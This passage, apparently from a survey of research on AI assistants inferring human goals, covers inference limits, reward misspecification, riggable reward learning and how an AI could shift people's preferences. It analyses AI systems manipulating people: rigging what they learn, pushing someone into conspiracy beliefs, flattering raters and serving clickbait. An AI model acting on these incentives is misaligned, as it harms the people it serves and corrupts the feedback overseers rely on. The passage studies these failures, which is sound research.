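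Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 0.25. The person puts a block at the side, which is the only good move for the wide shape and one of two equally good moves for the tall shape. A perfectly rational person would therefore make this move with probability 1 if they wanted the wide shape and 0.5 if they wanted the tall one. The odds on the wide shape double from 1:3 to 2:3, so the robot raises its probability to 0.4. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top.

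More generally, suppose the person's action is one of k best actions for the true goal and one of m for its rival, and the robot's earlier belief in the true goal is b. As the rationality parameter β grows, the new belief approaches

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

Lazarski and Fisac call this limit the inference ceiling. The robot's belief can't rise above it, however rational the robot assumes the person is. In the block game, the ceiling is below one half whenever b is less than one third. Putting the block on top doesn't help, because the robot then becomes sure of the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side, so the person has no way to get the wide shape.

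The ceiling applies to each action separately, so evidence can accumulate over a long task. Another move by the person with the same two-to-one likelihood ratio would raise the belief to 0.57, but here the robot's next move is the last.

### Interpreting an action as a signal

Lazarski and Fisac's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. The robot works this out in four steps:

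1. It imagines a person who ignores the robot and picks any good move.
2. It imagines a simple robot that interprets moves on that assumption and responds with some randomness.
3. It imagines a person who predicts how the simple robot will respond and chooses a move accordingly.
4. It interprets the real person's move as if it came from the person in step 3.

In the block game, a correctly placed block earns 1 point and a misplaced one loses 1. With b = 0.25 and β = 1 for the simple robot, the person in step 3 can expect these total rewards:

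| | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Person wants the wide shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Person wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, because that makes the simple robot sure of the goal. A block at the side is therefore evidence for the wide shape. It raises the real robot's belief in the wide shape to 0.55 if the person chooses between these moves with β = 2, and to 0.99 if β = 10.

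Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning solves the whole game optimally under two conditions. Each goal must have best signalling moves that no other goal shares, and signalling must not reduce the reward that the pair can earn. The first condition fails when a cook has 30 possible recipes and two possible next actions. The proof also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational. Lazarski and Fisac checked the method by calculation in the two-shape game but did not test it with people.

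The main concern is that people may not be trying to inform the robot. Suppose a quarter of people want the wide shape, the rest want the tall one, and nobody thinks about how the robot will interpret their move. The simple robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 75% of the time. The robot that looks for signals is right about everyone who wants the wide shape, but it misreads the half of those wanting the tall shape who happen to put their block at the side, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. It would do better than the simple robot only if more than a third of people chose their moves to inform it.

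Lazarski and Fisac reply that the signal-reading robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. If it misreads a block placed at the side, the person can put the next one on top. With the simple robot, someone who wants the wide shape can't learn how to get it, because neither move works.

### Behaviour does not determine both goals and rationality

In the block game, the robot knew how the person turned a goal into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without knowing this. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns reward functions into behaviour. The observer sees only the person's behaviour, p(R).

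Suppose a cook makes stew every night. Each of these pairs fits perfectly:

- The cook wants stew and plans well.
- The cook wants to avoid stew but always chooses the worst action for that goal.
- The cook has no preferences and follows a fixed routine.
- The cook wants only to perform exactly these actions, whatever comes of them.

All four can predict the same behaviour in every possible kitchen, so more observation won't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer allows every possible planner. The ambiguity Ng and Russell found in inverse reinforcement learning is milder, because an observer can reduce it by watching someone act optimally in many different environments.

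Preferring simple explanations does not resolve the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner do the opposite adds very little to the program, so "wants stew and plans well" is about as simple as "hates stew and plans perversely". The fixed routine is also simple, since it requires little more than a program that generates the cook's behaviour.

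They also argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than these, because it has to specify which of a person's habits are biases and how strong each one is. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it is open to doubt because an accurate account of someone's goals and biases, though complicated, might still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour, much as the laws of physics might be the shortest way to generate physical events. Even then, the problem of reversed signs would remain. If reversing both signs added three bits to the program, the perverse explanation would start with an eighth of the sensible one's probability, and no observation could lower that ratio.

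People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are reasonable and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. The Boltzmann model assumes that people are more likely to choose what is better for them, which rules out the stew-hating cook without any evidence.

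### The assumptions behind an update

Armstrong applies the same point to Bayesian updating in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*. He argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because the agent also needs an assumption that connects what people do with what they want. In goal inference, the likelihood plays this role.

A follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, describes someone who keeps returning to a restaurant for Sichuan hot pot and recommends it to friends. This is normally good evidence that they like the hot pot. It is much weaker evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant, and weaker for a different reason if their child owns it. A designer who writes down only a prior over dishes has not told the agent that these circumstances weaken the evidence.

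Assistance games usually assume that the person knows their own reward function and is noisily rational. Armstrong objects that neither is true of real people. He imagines someone who would refuse heroin if asked today, but would ask for more after being given some. An agent that assumes this person always knows what they want must find one reward function, possibly a very strange one, that makes both answers sensible.

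Rohin Shah, lead author on the vase study, replied that an agent that plays an assistance game optimally has no reason to distort its learning, as judged by the game's prior. He agreed that a bad prior or update rule can still cause bad behaviour, and that updating as if people were rational is "going to be very strange and probably unsafe". Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that assistance games are safer than plain inverse reinforcement learning because the person can tell the agent what not to do. Armstrong agreed that this helps slightly, but pointed out that an agent able to predict everything the person would say learns nothing from hearing it, so the result still depends on how the agent interprets those words.

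Designers can measure part of the bridging assumption by estimating β from people whose goals are known, as with the cursor paths mentioned earlier. They know those goals because they set the targets and assume that people tried to reach them. That assumption is reasonable for a cursor task, but nobody can assign a person's goals in life and then watch how that person pursues them.

### When the true goal is not on the list

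Even with a correct likelihood, the helper can't infer the true goal if its hypothesis space omits that goal. In the tiled kitchen described earlier, the fridge for salad is to the north-west, the stove for stew to the north-east and the flour for cake to the south-east. Suppose the cook wants an omelette, which is not on the helper's list, and the eggs are two tiles west and two south. The cook takes two steps south and then two west.

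The helper starts by treating the three dishes as equally likely. If it assumes β = 2, the two steps south raise its belief in cake above 0.99. The steps west count against cake, but the belief is still 0.79 when the cook reaches the eggs. Under the cake hypothesis, the whole route has a probability of about 0.00007, roughly a fiftieth of its probability if the cook were wandering at random. The helper's belief in cake doesn't reflect this poor fit because Bayes' rule rescales the beliefs to sum to one, keeping only how well each dish explains the route compared with the others.

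As observations accumulate, the agent can become confident in whichever wrong goal fits the person's actions least badly. If each action is 1.5 times as likely under one wrong goal as under another, even odds between them will grow to about 130 to one after 12 actions.

A robot can notice the problem by inferring how rational the person appears along with their goal. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) calls this measure of apparent rationality situational confidence. If the person's actions look nearly random under every listed goal, this suggests that none of those goals explains them, and the robot learns less from the person's input. The next table compares a helper that assumes β = 2 with one that initially considers β = 0, 0.5 and 2 equally likely.

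| | Belief in cake, β fixed at 2 | Belief in cake, β unknown | Probability that β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After two steps south | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| After two steps west | 0.79 | 0.43 | under 0.01 |

The second helper still can't name the omelette, but it has reason to stop fetching flour and ask an open question.

In the 2020 study's experiments with a robot arm, situational confidence helped the robot recognise when it couldn't explain demonstrations or physical corrections. The tasks were simple movements with only a few features to care about. A very flexible list of goals may always contain one that fits, so confidence stays high even though the inferred goal is wrong. The robot also can't tell from low confidence whether the list lacks the true goal or the model of the person is wrong.

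### Other explanations for a change in behaviour

Suppose a cook who has been browning onions for a stew walks to the flour cupboard. A helper could explain this in several ways:

| Explanation | What the cook might do next | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: the cook now wants cake | Turn off the stove and fetch sugar | Start on the cake |
| Mistaken belief: the cook thinks the stock is in there | Look inside, then try another cupboard | Point out the stock |
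| Growing skill: the cook has learned to thicken stew with flour | Stir flour into the pot, tonight and next time | Carry on with the stew |
| Mistake: the cook opened the wrong cupboard | Close it and open the one beside it | Carry on with the stew |
| Inconsistent preferences: the cook wants cake but also wants to avoid sugar | Start a cake and later regret it | Depends on which preference should count |

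The switching filter accounts only for new goals and random mistakes, so it treats a forgetful cook as indecisive or clumsy. It can't infer that pointing out the stock would solve the problem.

The helper might not need to infer a change in the person's goals. Armstrong notes that people want food when they are hungry and don't want it when they are full. A designer can describe this as two goals that replace each other or as one fixed reward function that depends on hunger. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, so the helper can't tell which is right by watching the person.

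*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models people who act sensibly on beliefs distorted by poor memory. The simulated user can look at an object in one room, then has to walk down a corridor and choose the exit marked with the same object. At each step, the user has a fixed chance of forgetting each remembered sighting. With perfect memory, the user takes a quick look and goes straight to the correct exit. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the user looks for longer, and with a 70% chance, the user sometimes goes back to check. A user who forgets immediately guesses without looking.

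An observer who assumed perfect memory could not make sense of the trip back. Zhu and colleagues instead infer the rate of forgetting with particles. Each particle holds one possible rate and a set of guesses about what the user currently remembers. After 45 steps, the average error in the estimated rate was 90% lower than after the first step.

They then trained an assistant that could remind the user of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, suggest a move. It rarely interrupted users with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones, and suggested moves to those who would immediately forget a reminder. These results come only from simulations in which the assistant knew how the world worked and what form the forgetting took. The user's goal was also always to find the matching exit, so the assistant never had to tell forgetfulness from a change of goal.

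### People who are still learning

Someone can also change their behaviour because they are learning which actions serve an unchanged goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A switching filter could infer a change of goal from each new genre.

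They study what an observer can infer from a learner's actions when the true reward function stays fixed and the observer doesn't see the rewards. They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner's average loss per step, compared with the best choice, shrinks to zero over time. A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to its current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates become accurate.

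An observer can do nearly as well as a no-regret learner by copying the learner's previous choice. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover how much the learner values the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers may like comedies just as much or not at all, so the observer cannot tell whether to suggest a comedy when the thriller is sold out.

With a Boltzmann learner, occasional worse choices provide the missing information. The observer counts how often the learner picks each option, then inverts the Boltzmann rule to convert these frequencies into rewards. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. But the observer must know β and can't estimate an option's value until the learner has tried it. The paper doesn't establish whether a similar guarantee holds when the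 error is measured by how closely the inferred reward function predicts the learner's eventual choices. It contains proofs but no tests with people.

### How much small errors matter

No model of a person will be exactly right, so designers need to know how errors in the model affect the inferred reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a slightly wrong model can lead to either a slightly wrong reward function or a completely wrong one.

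Their negative result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, they construct a person whose behaviour is almost identical to the model's predictions but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The construction changes the person's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

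Their positive result gives a limit on the average error:

$$E\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, E\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here θ* and θ̃ are the numbers that specify the true and inferred reward functions, π* is the person's real behaviour, and π̃ is the assumed model of it. D_KL measures how much π* and π̃ differ, averaged over the states the person visits, so halving this difference halves the limit. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

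The researchers simulated people who misjudged how the world worked, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning the task. Small errors in the model of the person caused only small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of where the players wanted to land improved as the researchers made the assumed model more like the players' real behaviour. These results are encouraging, but the experiments were easy because each had only one unknown number to infer.

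Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies which departures from the standard models of behaviour lead to faulty inferences, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) measures the size of the resulting errors. The error scale runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and inferred reward functions rank every policy in the same order. At 0.5, the two functions have little in common.

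| What is slightly wrong | What they prove about the error |
|---|---|
| The observed behaviour | It can come arbitrarily close to 1 |
| The discount factor | No guarantee below 0.5 is possible |
| The model of how actions change the world | No guarantee below 0.5 is possible |
| β in the Boltzmann model | It stays at 0, however wrong β is |

For example, suppose the helper assumes a discount factor of 0.99. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number. Adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ doesn't change the behaviour the helper predicts, because the additions cancel out over time. The helper therefore can't tell from the data whether to include them. If the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the additions no longer cancel, and each move leaves a bonus of 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 for standing by the fridge and 0 elsewhere, an inferred reward function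 that includes the additions gives the person 10 extra points for every step that ends there.

An error in β is harmless when only the relative sizes of the rewards matter, because it rescales them all by the same factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this fact to show that a reward function learned with the wrong β can still work well in new environments. But the error matters when a helper compares the rewards with something else. If the helper assumes β = 2 for a cook whose β is 0.5, it will infer rewards a quarter of their true size. It will then underestimate how bad a ruined dinner would be compared with an interruption, and ask too few questions.

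The optimistic and pessimistic results differ mainly in what they count as an error. Hong and colleagues bound the average error when the data identify a single best reward function. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case and allow for many reward functions fitting the data equally well, which is usually what happens. They also object that two reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders and still be very close by the distance measure Hong and colleagues use.

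The worst cases require a large set of possible reward functions. A helper with 30 fixed recipes can't add an arbitrary bonus for standing by the fridge, so a slightly wrong discount factor will usually change its belief only slightly after a few actions. But if the ratio between two likelihoods is wrong by 1% in the same direction at every action, the odds will be wrong by a factor of 2.7 after 100 actions. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions as a possible defence, but point out that the designer must then make sure it still contains the true one.

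## When the agent can change what the person wants

A helper with a wrong model of the cook infers the wrong goal by accident. Its own actions could also lead it to a convenient goal. It might phrase a question so that the cook answers "toast", or let the smell of warm bread fill the kitchen until the cook really wants toast. If the helper scores well by satisfying easy goals, it has a reason to do both.

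### What Bayes' rule guarantees

Suppose the cook's goal is fixed and the helper's model of the cook is correct. Before taking an action a, the helper can list every observation o that might follow, along with the belief in goal g that it would then hold. The average of those beliefs is

$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,P(g\mid o,a) = \sum_o P(o,g\mid a) = P(g\mid a) = P(g)$$

By Bayes' rule, each later belief multiplied by the probability of its observation equals the joint probability of that observation and the goal. Summing over all observations gives P(g | a). This equals P(g) because the cook already has the goal, so the helper's choice of action can't make it more or less likely. The helper's expected next belief therefore equals its current belief, whatever action it takes.

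In an earlier example, the helper gave goal A a probability of 0.6, and the cook's next action indicated the true goal with probability 0.8. The helper's belief in A would rise to 0.86 with probability 0.56 and fall to 0.27 with probability 0.44, so its average would still be 0.6. A question that the cook always answered correctly would move the belief to 1 or 0, with the same average. A better question moves the belief further, but the helper can't expect it to move in a chosen direction. The average is based on the helper's own probabilities, so an onlooker who knows that the cook wants A can rightly expect the helper's belief in A to rise.

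The guarantee fails if the helper's actions change the goal, or if the helper learns by some rule other than Bayes' rule applied to a correct model.

### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They allow any learning rule that gives each reward function R a probability once the agent's history h of actions and observations is complete. A learning process is uninfluenceable if it amounts to discovering a fact about the world:

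$$P(R\mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

Here μ is a possible environment. The environment determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's actions only help it find out which environment it is in. A process is riggable if acting differently can change the average reward function the agent expects to end up with. An uninfluenceable process can't be riggable, for much the same reason as in the derivation above.

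Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is worth 10 points and medicine 1, because banking is the easier career to succeed in. The same learning rule can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the child expects to hear:

| What the child expects | Kind of learning |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable: asking either parent reveals the same fact |
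| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Influenceable but not riggable: the choice of parent can change the answer, but the child can't tell in which direction |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable: the child picks a career by picking a parent |

Preventing rigging is not always enough. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays chess as white and earns a point if white wins, or plays as black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the colours. Each reward function keeps a probability of one half, so the process isn't riggable. But the agent still gains by swapping, because it then earns the point by losing, and losing on purpose is easier than winning.

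With a riggable process, the agent may even accept a sure loss. If asking the mother lowered the score by one point under both reward functions, a child who knew what each parent would say would still ask her, because that would score 9 and asking the father would score only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent's best policy do worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn.

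They also trained agents in a small grid with money one step to the north, a stethoscope one step to the south, the father one step away and the mother two. Every step cost 0.1 points. The standard agent adopted the first answer it heard, and gave each career half weight until then. A "counterfactual" agent took the right career to be whatever the mother would say if asked. Scored by the mother's answer, they did as follows:

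| What the agent expects | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, although it knows the answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

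In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking, for the same reason as the agent in the cake-or-death example. By its own calculation, it earns 4.9 points.

The counterfactual method works for any learning process. The designer replaces what the person will say with what they would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise "the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour" can write its own reward, but it gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead the reward that would have been written if nobody had switched it on. But the designer has to define in advance what counts as asking and answering, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. The method can also preserve a goal that the cook has good reason to drop. If the cook gives up on a salad because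 the helper mentions that the lettuce has gone off, the counterfactual goal is still to make a salad.

### Do assistance games escape rigging?

An assistance game fixes the person's reward function before play begins, so learning about it should be uninfluenceable. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an agent in such a game could still force a person to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise.

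The researcher Paul Christiano replied that he couldn't construct a Bayesian agent that would do this. To gain by making the cook say "toast", the helper would have to treat the word as evidence of what the cook wants. It would do that only if it didn't recognise its own effect on what the cook says, and then it would have no reason to try to make the cook say it. Christiano thought a designer could still create the problem by dictating how the agent updates on each observation, instead of giving it a model of how preferences produce behaviour, or by using a model in which the agent's actions cause the preferences.

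Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example. An AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, which is worth 5 points to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. It also believes that people report their tastes correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have just had heroin. Giving the person heroin has an expected value of −1 and would reveal nothing that the AI couldn't learn by asking, so the AI doesn't give it. But the AI's belief about how people report their tastes is wrong, because heroin makes people ask for more. If someone else supplied the first dose and the person asked for another, the AI's belief that they like heroin would rise to 0.73, and it would supply the second.

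Armstrong answered that a capable AI would predict the effect of the first dose. If it also had to assume that people are rational, it might conclude that the person values the combination of being forced to take heroin and having it. Similarly, an AI that assumed people were perfectly rational could threaten someone with a gun, hear them say they were happy, and infer that people enjoy being threatened.

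The argument resumed in 2020, in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. Shah distinguished an assistance game from a system with two separately designed parts, an estimator that updates beliefs by a fixed rule and a controller that maximises the score the estimator will give. If the controller has information that the estimator lacks, such as how a dose changes people's answers, it can exploit the gap. An agent playing an assistance game does both jobs and maximises expected reward under its original prior, so it has no gap to exploit. Armstrong replied that the two parts could have the same information about heroin and still lead the system to force it on someone, without either part exploiting the other. Shah didn't count that as rigging. Armstrong agreed that an agent can't rig its learning about something it can't influence, but warned that many designs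 only appear to meet this condition.

Shah's narrower point seems right, but it protects people less than it might appear, because the game's model of the person may be wrong. Many real systems also resemble the two-part design, because developers train one model to predict human approval and then another to obtain it.

### When the goal itself moves

If the helper's actions can change the cook's goal, P(g | a) no longer equals P(g), and the guarantee fails even for a perfect Bayesian with a correct model. In a switching filter, the switch probabilities then depend on what the helper does. The helper is right to expect its belief to change, because the goal will change too.

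Suppose the cook wants a salad. The helper earns 6 points for helping with a salad and 10 for helping with a stew, as long as the cook wants that dish. Warming the stock makes half of cooks switch to wanting stew, and the helper can see which dish they settle on. Warming it therefore earns 8 points on average, compared with 6 for leaving it cold. The helper's beliefs are accurate throughout, but it has an influence incentive because it scores higher by changing what the cook wants.

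Carroll and colleagues represent this with a dynamic-reward MDP, which adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to an ordinary MDP. The cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, which can score any event, even one that happens while the person is in a different cognitive state. People can therefore judge in advance what should happen to them after they change.

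In their main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it doesn't, he has his natural values at the next step. The two versions of Bob score the AI's choices like this:

| | Show nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural values | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

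An AI might maximise the sum of Bob's rewards, scoring each by the values he has at the time. Its first push scores -100 because Bob still has his natural values, and each later push scores 100.

| Steps | Total if the AI never shows theories | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influencing Bob yields more reward than leaving him alone when the interaction lasts at least three steps. Three steps of conspiracy theories score −300 when judged entirely by Bob's natural values, but 300 when judged by the conspiracy theorist's values, under which leaving Bob alone scores −300. No policy is best under both sets of values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Better inference wouldn't resolve it, because the AI already knows both sets of values exactly.

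### Planning further ahead, or less far

Carroll and colleagues prove that this kind of influence becomes optimal under fairly general conditions. Their theorem covers a deterministic world in which a person has one of two possible sets of values, and the AI can take an action that permanently changes the person from one set to the other. Suppose the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward from the changed person, judged by that person's new values, than it could ever earn without changing the person. Then, if the AI plans far enough ahead, every optimal policy changes the person.

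This happens because the agent loses a limited number of points by making the change, while its advantage grows with every step. A gain of 0.1 points per step would eventually outweigh even a loss of 1,000 points, although it would take more than 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, who recovers once the AI stops, but the same arithmetic applies.

Shortening an AI's planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people. An AI that looks only two steps ahead doesn't try to influence Bob, and one that looks a single step ahead can't learn a manipulation that takes five steps. But some influence earns reward immediately and causes harm later. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user distrust future recommendations, so a recommender that plans one step ahead keeps serving it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon might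 give the recommender an incentive to build addictive habits in users.

Lengthening an AI's planning horizon can make influencing someone more attractive at first and then less attractive. In one constructed example, influence costs 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points, with the reward falling by a point at each later step. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence is the better choice only for an AI that plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead. A designer would therefore have to know which kinds of influence are possible before choosing a horizon.

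### Whose values should count?

Changing the horizon doesn't settle whose values the AI should serve, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Besides Bob and the clickbait reader, they use a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will dislike the life once he becomes a poet.

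The table shows what each objective leads an AI to do. Bob starts with his natural values, Derek with his ambition, and the reader with some trust in the recommendations.

| Objective | Values that score each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Shows him theories | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
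| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Shows him theories | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had by then without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained reward | Those of the moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
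| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable reward | Every set the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Final reward draws on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but it gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward does. Even if there is only one step, the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories, because doing so scores 100 under the values he ends up with, while leaving him alone scores only 10 under his natural values. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training language models on human ratings. Raters judge a response after reading it, so a model can earn higher ratings by flattering them, sounding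 authoritative or hiding information.

Initial reward can lock in a person's old values, because new values would not affect the score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designer records his values, the AI will keep him that way, and pull him back if he starts to recover. Recording his values again later may not help, because he will still approve of being one. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's values at the outset might likewise encourage unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Initial reward can also drive someone away from the values it serves. Derek's ambition favours a life that will make him lose that ambition, and the AI would keep him writing poems however unhappy he became.

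Another of their imagined cases is set in the cooking game Overcooked. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and a player comes to enjoy whichever they carry. Suppose the player starts out enjoying only plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the player gives in and carries onions, since each soup then offers three enjoyable deliveries instead of one. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to block the onions so that the player doesn't start to like them.

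Natural-shift reward allows for people growing out of their old values. But it gives the AI no credit for helping someone develop better values than they would have developed alone, and it fails in Derek's case because his ambition would have lasted if nobody had intervened. Constrained reward forbids the AI to alter that natural development at all, so a tutor that gave a student a love of chemistry would break the rule. An AI with myopic reward serves clickbait and is less capable. This approach also relies on the system being truly short-sighted, which can be hard to establish.

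Privileged reward works only if the designer picks the right values. One proposal is to use what a person would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that condition and ask. Even good values could have the same effect as Derek's ambition, leading the AI to push the person into a life that makes them abandon those values.

Unambiguously desirable reward is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a plan π only if, for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach,

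$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

EU_θ is the plan's expected total reward under R_θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The AI picks an allowed plan that no other allowed plan can improve on under some values without doing worse under others. In terms of expected reward, no version of the person then has reason to wish that the AI had never existed.

Doing nothing is often the only plan that satisfies this rule, as it is for Bob. Any set of values that the AI could induce can also rule out a plan, even values that only manipulation could produce. The rule can still approve questionable influence. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one fewer than he aims for. The AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. Every version of him prefers drinking two units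 to one, so the plan passes. The new anxiety doesn't count against the plan, because each reward function includes a fixed score for the anxiety that comes with it, whatever the AI does.

In the three main examples, only the constrained and unambiguously desirable objectives avoid pushing people to want something different. They either keep the AI from acting or restrict it to its default of serving news. That may be acceptable for a kitchen helper, which can fetch and chop without trying to change anyone's tastes, but it would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

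### Past, present and future selves

The same problem arises when people make such decisions for themselves. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that you have no stable standard for rationally making a decision that changes who you are, because the standard changes with you. L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard similarly deny that such choices have a rational basis. On this view, Derek can't decide whether to become a poet by asking which life he would prefer, since the answer depends on which life he is living.

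Richard Pettigrew thinks a rational choice is possible, and proposes using a weighted average of the utility functions of a person's different selves. If Bob's natural values get a weight of w and the conspiracy theorist's values get 1 − w, showing him nothing scores 10w − 100(1 − w) per step, and showing him theories scores −100w + 100(1 − w). Showing him nothing scores higher only if w is above about 0.65. With equal weights, the AI would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, so the choice of weights settles most of the moral question.

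Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's theory a step forward but raise two difficulties. Someone who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the utilities, since Bob's natural score of −100 may already reflect how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. Averaging the scores requires a point to mean the same to both selves, and either self could try to sway the average by exaggerating. If natural Bob reported −10,000 for being shown conspiracy theories, the other Bob could report 20,000.

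A related debate concerns nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the person ends up better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, and suggests requiring approval both before and after. Bob's conversion would pass Paul and Sunstein's test but fail Pettigrew's. Derek approves of his career beforehand but dislikes it afterwards, so it would fail both. Unambiguously desirable reward extends Pettigrew's requirement to plans with many steps.

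A person's later approval can be weak evidence that an assistant served them well. Alice asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, but the Alice who made the request might be horrified. Economists since Thomas Schelling have studied how people enforce rules on themselves, sometimes by relying on someone else to hold them to a plan. Alice's original request has some authority because she foresaw the later ones and asked for help against them. This doesn't settle what to do if she has since thought the matter over and changed her mind.

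### Evidence that machines influence people

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) measured how often a robot could change people's choices. They asked 51 people to clear two bottles off a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each person said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers made the other bottle the robot's preferred goal.

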